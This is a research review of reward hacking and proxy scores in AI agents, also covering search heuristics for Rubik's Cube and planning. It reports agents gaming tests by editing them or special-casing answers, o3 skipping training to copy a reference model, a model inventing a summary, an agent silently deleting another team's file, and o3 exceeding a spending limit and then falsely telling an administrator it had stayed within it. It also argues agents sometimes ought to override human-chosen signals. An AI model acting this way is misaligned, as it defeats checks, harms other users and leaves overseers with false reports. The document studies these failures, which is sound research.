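Isolating the effect of extra search requires holding the model and the scorer fixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated robot. The robot's model proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences, and a second simulator predicted their results and picked one. The researchers put known errors into the second simulator so they could compare its choices with those of an accurate one.

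With more candidates, the program chose more unsafe actions that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe. One test used the same saved decisions for each number of candidates and let the program choose only among actions predicted to be safe. It chose an unsafe one 95 times with 5 candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. A safety filter based on the same predictions can't remove these errors.

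Yet the robot benefited from the search on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent when the simulator was accurate. On one group of tasks, safe completions fell from 41 of 50 to 35 of 50 as the candidates increased from 30 to 75, but the researchers chose that group because it showed a decline, and the drop could be due to chance. Stronger search did find more of the scorer's errors, and on average those errors removed about half of the gain that the accurate simulator gave.

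Choosing at random with a preference for high scores raised safe completion to about 52 or 53 per cent for two of the three kinds of error, slightly above the result from always taking the accurate simulator's top choice. The difference may be chance, but a plausible explanation is that even the accurate simulator looked only five control steps ahead, so its score was also a proxy for finishing the task.

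Joo and Klabjan's result and two other studies together suggest that a better model, unlike a larger search, is often less vulnerable to a given scorer when the amount of search stays the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the KL divergence at which its true score peaked and the gap between its proxy and true scores were almost the same. A comparison of two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

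Stronger agents also have more successes to lose. Without a score, GPT-5 solved far more cubes from text than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so GPT-5 could lose more solved cubes to a bad score even if both models lost the same proportion of their successes. A fair comparison would measure what proportion of its unguided successes each agent loses.

None of the searches in this section can detect a bad scorer and stop using it. A best-of-n program always takes the top score, however strong the model behind it. GPT-5 could abandon the layer score because it had other evidence, which the website agent in Park and Choi's experiment lacked. That experiment used only one agent model, so it doesn't show whether a more capable agent would have been more sceptical of its own changes.

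An experiment could separate the ability to reject a score from the other effects by giving weaker and stronger models the same problems and the same number of candidates. In one condition a program would always follow the score, and in another the model could overrule it. If stronger models lost less only when they could overrule the score, their advantage would come from judging the score. If they lost less in both conditions, better candidates could explain at least part of the advantage.

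## When do agents keep to a proxy that departs from the goal?

Agents often keep to a faulty measure when they can satisfy it and doing so counts as success. GPT-5 dropped the layer score on the Rubik's Cube, but when researchers gave it software repair tasks that each included one deliberately wrong test, it made that test pass in 76 per cent of them. GPT-5 lost nothing by dropping the layer score, because the score had earned it nothing and only a solved cube counted as success. In the software repair tasks, the checker accepted only code that passed every test, including the wrong one.

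### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. They started from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, where the task is to repair real software projects with many files. Both use unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter these tests to contradict the written task.

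In the "one-off" version of each task, one expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for a certain input might have to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same input has to give both answers. There were 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench repairs, each in both versions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. In the main experiments, their instructions were to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. A pass therefore meant the agent had broken its instructions.

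On the conflicting SWE-bench repairs, GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50 per cent and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in 49 per cent. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 examples to classify across two set-ups. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of the one-off problems. One possible reason is that a contradiction is easier to spot in a short problem than in a large project.

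Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two incompatible checks both passed. Claude models used test editing for more than 79 per cent of their cheating on the conflicting repairs, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods open.

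Lack of skill explains little of this. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier. But cheating in a large project also requires some understanding of the code, so the hardest tasks may also have been hard to cheat on.

*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that models exploit the scoring of realistic tasks, in which they have to make existing code run faster, as well as contradictory ones. The realistic tasks matter because real tasks are rarely impossible, and the post argues that contradictory tasks show whether models exploit bad specifications, which is different from how they behave on realistic problems.

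### Cheating when an honest solution exists

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also found frontier models cheating on tasks that could be solved honestly. In one task from RE-Bench, its collection of AI research problems, the agent has to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained model almost the same. The scorer times the script and compares the resulting model with a reference copy, so an agent can copy the reference and skip the training.

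METR reported that o3 exploited this task in almost every run. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, found exploits in all 10 of its runs, as judged by a language model. In one of them, o3 wrote that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which adapted METR's task and three other scenarios, found that o3 cheated by far the most of the five models it compared.

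In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR attributes the models' cheating to misalignment, on the grounds that they know it goes against users' intentions and do it anyway. METR found the cases partly by monitoring the models' written reasoning. If METR is right, the cheating was reward hacking and not misguided search.

The claim looks too general, because some cheating may not be deliberate. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, asked models about their own cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The models called it wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. UK AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. A model's answer afterwards is weaker evidence than its reasoning during the task, though, because the model may be excusing itself.

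In one *ImpossibleBench* case, the task was to stop a program from using two outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task.

### How much do models differ?

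Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat. Its measure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports:

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
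| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The ranking of the best models is uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

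Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a score. In one scenario, someone asks the agent to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed the space but caused harm that the amount of free space doesn't measure, so it is a proxy problem only in a loose sense. Other cases involve tampering with the scorer, which is much closer to what happened in *ImpossibleBench*.

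The table also shows large differences between models from the same company. Google's range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic's from 4.1 to 14.1. OpenAI's models may also vary, though the evidence comes from different tests. According to Forkast, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol is near the top of Gray Swan's table. So capability doesn't seem to make a high rate of cheating unavoidable.

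### A key that opens nothing

A proxy can influence an agent even when nobody rewards the agent for following it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, had to move through grid mazes to reach a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text. In the mazes where a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

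They then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

If the model had no preference between the paths, the probability of a rate at least that far from 50 per cent in 100 runs would be about 0.001. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same mazes without the key, but they don't report how often the model took that path in those runs. It may have favoured the path for another reason, such as a tendency to move in a certain direction first. Success fell from 75.5 per cent without the key to 71.4 per cent with it, but a difference of about four runs in 100 could easily be due to chance.

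Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association would be a much weaker pull than a failing test. The key earned no reward, and the model reached the goal in nearly every run of the maze without a door. Still, the result shows that an agent can be drawn to something that only looks like progress, even without being shown a score.

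### What the proxy pays and who judges success

The proxy in *ImpossibleBench* was a reliable source of reward, unlike the layer score on the cube. An agent that cheated passed the tests, while an agent that wrote correct code got another failure message and another turn. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback by allowing several submissions instead of one. The average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs rose from 33 to 38 per cent. Honest success on the original tasks also rose, from 80 to 83 per cent, so the feedback was useful when the tests were right.

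They then let agents that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The models and the wrong tests had not changed, so much of the earlier cheating must have depended on having no accepted way to finish honestly. The strict instructions had already told agents to stop and explain, but without the phrase, doing so did not end the run. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to the new option, so this explanation doesn't fit every model equally well.

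An exact test of success doesn't prevent cheating if it tests the wrong thing. In many cybersecurity benchmarks, an agent succeeds by submitting a hidden string called a flag, which is meant to show that it has broken into a system. This check is as exact as the one for a solved cube, but an agent can pass it without breaking in if it finds the flag in a published solution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 such tasks and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of their successful runs under ordinary instructions. CubeBench avoids this problem because an agent can change the cube only by turning its faces, so any route to a solved state is legitimate.

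Extra hidden tests can bring the check closer to the goal, but they may catch less reward hacking than designers hope. *EvilGenie (2025)*, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that hidden tests added very little to detection beyond its other methods. A language-model judge was already highly effective in clear cases.

Reward can't be the whole explanation, because agents also copy cheats that have failed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before they saw anyone else's submission, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

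Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labelled "rejected". If agents cheated only because cheating was rewarded, the "rejected" label should have stopped them. They may have learned how to cheat from the example, or they may have taken it as a sign that cheating was normal on the team.

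### How far do instructions help?

Instructions can make a very large difference, but the difference depends on the task. These are GPT-5's cheating rates on the conflicting versions of the two benchmarks:

| Tasks | Instructions | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Loose | 92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Strict | 1 |
| SWE-bench | Loose | 66 |
| SWE-bench | Strict | 54 |
| SWE-bench | Strict, with a way to ask for help | 9 |

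The loosest instructions on LiveCodeBench asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so it's debatable whether passing the tests was cheating. A second version left out the request to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. They may have assumed that passing was part of the job, which is usually a sensible assumption in programming. The strict version told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. This almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent of the problems.

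In the replication of METR's result, clearer instructions did not stop o3 from copying the reference model. It kept doing so after a sentence told it not to, and again after a complete rewrite of the prompt. When the replication added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only 3 of 10 runs. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is about 0.003 (Fisher's exact test). The warning added a penalty for cheating but no new information about the task, which fits the idea that o3 already understood the task and was pursuing the score. The evidence comes from a single task with ten runs per version, though, and o3 cheated again when the prompt presented the work as an ordinary request from a colleague.

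Kouremetis found a similar pattern across many more models. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent with explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, so an agent given a list of forbidden actions can still look for others that aren't on the list.

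Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models not to use the exact exploit being measured in each of eight settings. Every model they tested this way cheated less, except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They point out that someone giving an agent a real task wouldn't know every possible exploit in advance, so instructions would probably help less there.

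### What did training reward?

The large differences between models most likely come from training. The most direct evidence is from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four open-weight models with versions that developers had trained further, using reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, many of them in mathematics and programming. All four of these versions cheated more often than the originals, by 32 to 170 per cent.

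The increase averaged 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent elsewhere. This would make sense if training on programming tasks had rewarded passing tests by any means. But some of the increase could be a side effect of greater skill, since the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and may not have got far enough to cheat.

In one setting used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an agent has to summarise several articles, but the file for one is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and made up a summary. It could have reported the empty file without affecting its other answers. When the researchers told agents to skip any task they couldn't do, cheating in this setting fell to 7 per cent for Grok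 and below 3 per cent for all the other models.

More reasoning didn't make agents return to the real task. All six models cheated somewhat more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Both Claude models also cheated at or near their highest rates with no reasoning. Thinking for longer may help an agent see how to exploit the measure as well as see that it is wrong.

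Rubik's Cube runs are very different from this kind of training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training tasks, but programming tasks with automatic tests are standard, while tasks that reward a model for completing layers of a cube would be very unusual. GPT-5 probably learned a habit of getting tests to pass and no comparable habit of raising layer scores. Nobody has tested this, and a direct test would be difficult without access to the training data.

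### Two readings of an agent that overrides a signal

When an agent overrides a signal that people gave it, the most charitable interpretation is that it understands what the signal was for. GPT-5's behavior on the cube is good evidence for this. It dropped the layer score only after several failed attempts to use it, and it kept working toward a solved cube. It seems to have treated the score as evidence about the goal and given it less weight when it stopped helping.

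People often choose bad measures, so they need agents that can override the measures they are given. An agent that never did so would repeat every mistake its designers made in choosing a measure. In *ImpossibleBench*, the agent that behaves well refuses to satisfy a test.

The less comfortable interpretation is that the agent trusts its own judgement over signals people chose, and the signal on the cube happened to be poor. GPT-5 never showed that the layer score was misleading, and a slightly deeper search with the same score would have worked. An agent that drops a signal whenever its own search goes badly will also drop good signals.

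Two tests of o3 show that this happens in practice. OpenAI's published safety evaluation of the model reports that, in a hacking test, o3 sometimes mistook small setbacks for serious failures and changed its whole strategy. In another test, o3 had a limit of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. It raised the limit to 500 to finish the job, and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Misplaced confidence doesn't fully explain the second case, since o3 had no reason to think the limit was a mistake. But the limit was also a signal that people chose, and overriding it removed their control over how much the agent could spend.

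Whether an agent should trust itself depends on how reliable it is compared with the signal. Suppose that an agent and a signal each choose between two options and make independent mistakes. The agent is right with probability q and the signal with probability p. When they disagree, the agent is the one that is right with probability

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time should usually override a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, because the agent is right in 73 per cent of their disagreements. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the same agent is right in only 31 per cent of disagreements, so it will usually be wrong when it is confident enough to override the signal.

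*ImpossibleBench* offers some evidence that models can tell good signals from bad ones. The strict instructions invited agents to question the tests, which could have led them to reject correct tests as well. On the original LiveCodeBench problems, where the tests were valid, Zhong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success between the loose and strict instructions. Letting agents stop and ask for help reduced performance only slightly on the original SWE-bench tasks. These results are encouraging for programming, where an agent can compare a test with a written specification, but they are weaker evidence about signals an agent can't check, such as a limit whose purpose nobody has explained.

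The cube evidence fits both interpretations. The layer score was a poor guide to the next turn, so an agent would have dropped it whether it had judged the score correctly or simply preferred its own methods. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to establish an agent's goals, so they trained a small network to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, where the model took the walls and goal of a maze to be. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were sensible in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been errors about the maze, although changing the internal activity didn't reliably change the model's moves.

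To tell the two interpretations apart by behaviour, researchers would need a correct signal that sometimes looks wrong to the agent. The exact-distance score suggested earlier would work for the cube, because it would sometimes favour breaking up a white cross that the agent had just finished. An agent that wants a solved cube should learn to follow that score after seeing it work, even if that means breaking up the cross, whereas an agent that mainly trusts its own method would keep the cross and go on to the corners.

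## How can a progress signal be given so that it helps?

A designer can improve a progress score, or arrange the search so that the score's errors do less damage. Both approaches work well on the Rubik's Cube when an ordinary program runs the search. There is much less evidence about language-model agents, which read a score and decide how to use it.

### Exact distances for part of the cube

A sticker count misleads partly because it doesn't measure moves. A pattern database is a table that gives the exact number of moves needed to solve one part of a puzzle, ignoring the rest. Culberson and Schaeffer introduced such tables for sliding puzzles, and Korf's *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (1997) applied them to the cube, counting a half turn as one move.

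The cube's eight corner pieces have 88,179,840 possible arrangements. Korf's program ran a breadth-first search from the solved arrangement and recorded how many moves away each arrangement was. These distances range from 0 to 11, so each fits in half a byte and the whole table takes 42 megabytes. Two smaller tables cover six edge pieces each. Building all three took about an hour, and they work for every scramble.

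These tables never overestimate the number of moves left. Any sequence that solves the whole cube also solves its corners and each group of edges, so the cube needs at least as many moves as any of them. If the corners need 8 moves and the two groups of edges need 7 and 9, the cube needs at least 9. The program has to take the largest value instead of the sum, because one turn moves four corners and four edges, and a sum could count the same turn several times.

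Korf used the tables in iterative-deepening A* (IDA*). The program sets a limit on solution length and follows one sequence of moves at a time. It turns back when the moves made so far plus the table's estimate exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 17 and the program has made 10 moves. If the table gives 8, any solution through this position takes at least 18 moves, so the program abandons the position. If the table gives 7, the program continues. If it runs out of sequences without finding a solution, it starts again with a limit of 18. It never abandons a position that could lead to a solution within the limit, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one.

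A search like this can't get stuck on a plateau or at a local optimum, because it uses the score only to rule positions out and doesn't need it to improve from one move to the next. An estimate that is too low makes the search slower but never makes it miss the solution.

Korf's program found shortest solutions of 16 to 18 moves for ten random cubes. With a simpler heuristic, which adds up how far each edge piece is from its solved position and divides by four, Korf estimated that searching to 18 moves would take over 250 years. With the tables, it should take less than four weeks.

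The size of the table matters in a simple way. Suppose a puzzle has n states, the table has m entries and each position offers about b moves. A typical state is then about log_b n moves from the goal, and a typical table value is about log_b m. The search has to make up the difference, so it examines about

b^(log_b n − log_b m) = n/m

positions. For Korf's tables this predicts 250 billion positions, and the average was 353 billion. Doubling the memory should therefore roughly halve the search.

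A corner table that counted quarter turns would also fix both of the sticker-score failures described earlier. After a half turn of the front face, the corners are two quarter turns from solved, so the first correct turn improves the score. On the cube with the sticker trap, the corners are three quarter turns from solved. The correct turn reduces that distance to two, while the turn that gains four stickers increases it to four.

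The tables give a hill climber much less help on a well-scrambled cube. Their combined value averages 8.9 and never exceeds 11, although most positions need about 18 moves, so large regions of the search have nearly the same score. The corner table also can't serve as a goal test, because only one of the roughly 490 billion positions with every corner solved is completely solved.

### Distances learned from practice

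Tables become impractical for larger cubes, but a neural network can estimate the distance without storing an entry for each arrangement. DeepCubeA, a program from 2019, trained its network on the rule that a cube is one move further from solved than its best neighbour. If the lowest estimate among a cube's neighbours is 6, training pushes the cube's own estimate toward 7. The solved cube always counts as 0, so accurate values gradually spread outward from it. DeepCubeA then used the estimates in a variant of A*.

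*A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, CayleyPy. The program scrambles a solved cube with random turns and trains a network to predict the number of turns. To solve a cube, it runs a beam search that keeps the positions with the lowest predictions. Random turns partly undo one another, so their number isn't the true distance to the solved cube, but the search mainly depends on ranking positions correctly.

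These are results on DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes, whose shortest solutions average 20.64 quarter turns:

| Method | Positions kept at each step | Average solution | Shortest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | (not a beam search) | 21.50 | 60.3 |
| EfficientCube | 262,144 | 21.26 | 69.6 |
| CayleyPy, one network | 262,144 | 21.14 | 75.4 |
| CayleyPy, one network | 16.8 million | 20.69 | 97.3 |

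EfficientCube, from *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), predicts the next move instead of the distance to the solved state, and keeps the move sequences with the highest combined probability.

The last two rows use the same kind of network, so most of CayleyPy's lead comes from a wider search. In slides on the work, *A machine learning approach that beats Rubik's cubes* (2025), the same team compared networks trained on 8 billion and 524 billion examples. The extra training took more than a week but shortened the average solution by only a fraction of a move.

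The network depends on this help, as results from narrower searches show. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) trained CayleyPy networks and tested them at several beam widths, with a limit of 100 moves per cube. The search solved 0.1 per cent of cubes when it kept 8 positions, 68.7 per cent when it kept 64, and all of them when it kept 512.

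Morozov and colleagues' own method solved 98.4 per cent with 8 positions. It trains one policy to scramble the cube and another to undo the scramble, and penalises long routes. They prove that if the average route is as short as possible, the policies use only shortest routes. Training only approximates that minimum, and with 262,144 positions the two methods found solutions of almost the same length.

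Learned scores also work where no practical table exists. On 43 cubes of size 4×4×4 from a 2023 competition with more than a thousand teams, the best submitted solutions averaged 53.49 moves. Solutions found with a single CayleyPy network averaged 48.98 moves and were shorter than the best submission on every cube.

A score this good might let GPT-5 solve CubeBench's long tasks, though nobody has tested this. A beam search that keeps 512 positions over 24 moves needs about 512 × 12 × 24 = 147,000 evaluations, about a third of the 438,000 turns GPT-5 averaged per long cube. But CubeBench returns the score only after a turn of the real cube, and moving that cube back and forth between 512 positions would take far more turns.

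### Relying less on any one score

A search can also use several imperfect scores. The simplest safe way is to keep a separate queue for each score and explore the best position from each queue in turn.

A program that alternates between two progress scores can rely on one when the other stops improving. For example, suppose a cube's front and back faces have each made a half turn. Undoing these takes four quarter turns, and the face score improves only on the last, but the number of correct stickers rises from 30 to 42 after the first two. The program can therefore follow the sticker count until the face score improves. If the sticker count gets stuck instead, the program wastes only about half of its effort on it. Adding the two scores gives less protection, because a large error in one can outweigh the other.

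Random choices help when all the scores are wrong. For example, a program might pick a waiting position at random one time in five. If 1,000 positions are waiting, the one that leads out of a trap has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being picked this way at each step. The program can improve the odds by grouping positions by score and number of moves made, then picking a random group and a random position within it. With 20 groups and 10 positions in the right one, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Novelty-based methods improve the odds in a similar way. Unlike GPT-5's random shakes, all these methods keep the old positions in memory.

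The planner LAMA alternates between the FF heuristic, which is calculated as if actions never undid anything, and a count of landmarks, which are facts that every solution must make true at some point. If a parcel has to cross the sea and only one ship sails, being on that ship is a landmark. A count of delivered parcels stays flat until the parcel arrives, but a landmark count improves when the parcel is loaded onto the ship. The improvement remains after the parcel leaves the ship, unless it has to board again. On the cube, counting landmarks would add little to a count of correct pieces, because a piece can usually reach its correct place by several routes, with no intermediate position required.

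In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) tested such heuristics separately on 720 planning tasks, using greedy best-first search. A heuristic with almost no information solved 116 tasks. A plain count of unmet goals, which resembles the sticker count, solved 334, and the FF heuristic solved 350. Landmark counting alone solved 317, so it doesn't necessarily beat counting goals. The result for goal counting also shows that a crude score can be very useful when the search remembers its alternatives. These tests didn't combine heuristics, so they don't show how much LAMA gains from alternating.

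Chervov and colleagues provide direct evidence that combining scores helps. They trained many networks on different random scrambles, ran a separate search with each one, and kept the shortest solution to each cube. On the 4×4×4 cubes, using 29 networks reduced the average solution length from 48.98 moves to 46.51. The best combination included some networks that left several cubes unsolved, because each found the shortest solution to one or two others.

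The benefit was smaller on the ordinary cube. In the paper's main table, 26 networks found a shortest solution for 98.4 per cent of cubes, compared with 97.3 per cent for one network, but elsewhere the text gives 97.6 per cent for the same result. Extra networks also need more computation. Each doubling of the beam's width shortened 4×4×4 solutions by about one move, so a single beam 29 times as wide might have shortened them more than 29 networks did. That beam wouldn't have fitted in the memory of one graphics processor, while separate searches can run on separate machines.

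### Letting a model write the heuristic

A language model can write a heuristic once, as code, and leave the search to an ordinary planner. Gestrin and Seipp describe an earlier example, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), in which models wrote a Python heuristic for each family of problems. These heuristics let otherwise weak planners compete with strong ones.

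Gestrin and Seipp wanted one heuristic that would work on any planning problem. Their system prompts a language model to write a modified version of an existing heuristic in C++. It tests the new program on 100 training tasks and scores it by how many it solves and how quickly. A MAP-Elites archive sorts the programs by speed and accuracy, so slow but well-informed heuristics aren't compared directly with fast, crude ones. Each run made 320 attempts and cost about $16 to $33 in model fees.

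The best evolved heuristic solved 368 of the 720 test tasks, while the strongest of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. The test tasks came from different families of problems than the training tasks. But Gestrin and Seipp highlighted this heuristic because it did best on the test among similar evolved ones, so some of its 16-task lead may come from choosing it after seeing the results.

The winning program corrects a known weakness of the FF heuristic. It computes FF and adds a penalty when several actions in the simplified plan change the same thing. If the plan sends one truck to two towns, for example, the penalty accounts for driving that FF leaves out. The models had rediscovered FF without seeing its code. The nine runs that started from the nearly uninformative heuristic had more varied results than those that started from FF, and three of the nine beat every FF run in training.

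A high training score can also overstate how useful a model-written heuristic is. The program with the highest training score solved only 306 test tasks, fewer than FF or a plain count of goals. Training performance is itself a proxy for usefulness, so a designer should check a chosen heuristic on problems that weren't used to choose it.

More reasoning effort raised the share of the models' programs that worked the first time from 73.0 to 83.4 per cent, but the working programs were no better.

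### Can a model use its search history instead?

A heuristic normally evaluates only the current position. A language model can also read what it has already tried, which should help it avoid unproductive areas. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested whether this gives the model an advantage.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was used in two roles. In one, it scored possible moves given the current state and the goal, and an ordinary best-first search used the scores to choose which to explore. In the other, it wrote out the whole search, with every earlier step in view. Both versions learned first from examples of best-first search, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the problem in few steps.

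Kang and colleagues also tried two ways of writing the history. The plain version recorded each move and the resulting state. The labelled version gave every state a number and recorded which state each move started from. These are the percentages of problems solved, with the average number of search steps in brackets:

| Method | Blocks World | Grid navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local heuristic | 99.8 (8.6) | 100.0 (17.0) | 99.1 (64.1) |
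| Plain history | 97.3 (8.3) | 94.9 (14.8) | 85.9 (63.5) |
| Labelled history | 100.0 (7.3) | 100.0 (14.3) | 89.6 (52.8) |

With a plain history, the model searched slightly more efficiently but solved fewer problems. Labels improved both results. The local heuristic had an advantage in *Sokoban* because the environment computed each new state for it, while in the other versions the model had to work out the states itself. When Kang and colleagues blocked invalid moves, the labelled version solved 98.9 per cent and still took fewer steps than the local heuristic.

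Most failures with the plain history were mistakes in reporting the answer. In grid navigation, the search had already found a route in 94 per cent of the failed cases, but the model then wrote down the wrong plan. If those count as successes, the plain version found a route in about 99.7 per cent of problems. In *Sokoban*, the same correction raises the success rate from 85.9 per cent to about 96 per cent. So the history seems to have helped the model choose where to search, and the model's main difficulty was keeping track of the steps that had led to the goal.

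Training also improved a poor heuristic. The local version began by imitating distance to the goal, which often leads into dead ends on a grid with obstacles. Reinforcement learning then reduced its average search in grid navigation from 20.3 steps to 17.0.

The natural equivalent for an agent solving the cube is a log that numbers each position and records its parent position, the move that led to it and its score. Kang and colleagues tested only this small model, which they trained on the log's format, so whether such a log would help a much larger model is unknown.

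### Rewarding verified intermediate results

Some tasks have intermediate results that a program can check. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, used them to train models that answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. Their training questions came with known chains of facts leading to the answer. Each fact is a subgoal with a weight, and the weights for a question add up to 1. The reward is

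R = R_final + 0.3 × R_sub,

where R_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_sub is the total weight of the subgoals that the agent reached. An agent that finds facts with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 but gives the wrong answer gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

In any single attempt, a correct answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one, because the subgoals can add at most 0.3. The protection is weaker when rewards are averaged over many attempts, for the same reason as in the time-limited cube runs discussed earlier. A strategy that always finds every intermediate fact but never the answer earns 0.3 per attempt, so a strategy that earns either 1.3 or nothing must succeed more than about 23 per cent of the time to beat it. The first strategy is unlikely to earn more here, because the agent normally needs the intermediate facts to find the answer, but it could in tasks where the subgoals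 are less closely tied to the goal.

Luo and colleagues removed the subgoal reward and left the rest of the system in place, which shows what it added to the final reward:

| Benchmark | With subgoal reward (%) | Final reward only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven sets of general questions | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| InfoSeek-Eval | 47.8 | 44.5 |

The gains are consistent but small. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions, the difference is about 15 questions and could be due to chance. Other parts of the system mattered more on this benchmark. Removing the hints the system gives to struggling agents during training lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing the initial training on successful examples lowered it by 13.0 points.

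The method also requires the designer to know the route to the answer in advance. That is reasonable for training, but impossible for a problem that nobody has solved. The *TextCraft* experiments showed that a wrong subgoal can do more harm than having none.

In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, the computer verifies each step, but a valid step isn't necessarily useful. In *LeanProgress*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps a proof still needs. Adding this prediction to a best-first search raised the share of theorems proved from about 41 to about 45 per cent. The original search ranked steps by the probability a language model gave them, so the gain is over another search guide, not over a final reward alone. Although Lean verifies every step leading to the prediction, the prediction itself is only an estimate, like a learned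 distance on the cube.

### Presenting a score to an agent

The most useful precaution is to also run the agent without the score. Gao and colleagues did this. Without that comparison, the 10 cubes GPT-5 solved with the layer score in the text view might have looked like evidence that the score worked. The comparison has to use the kind of input the agent will have in practice, since the same score seemed to help when GPT-5 had only pictures.

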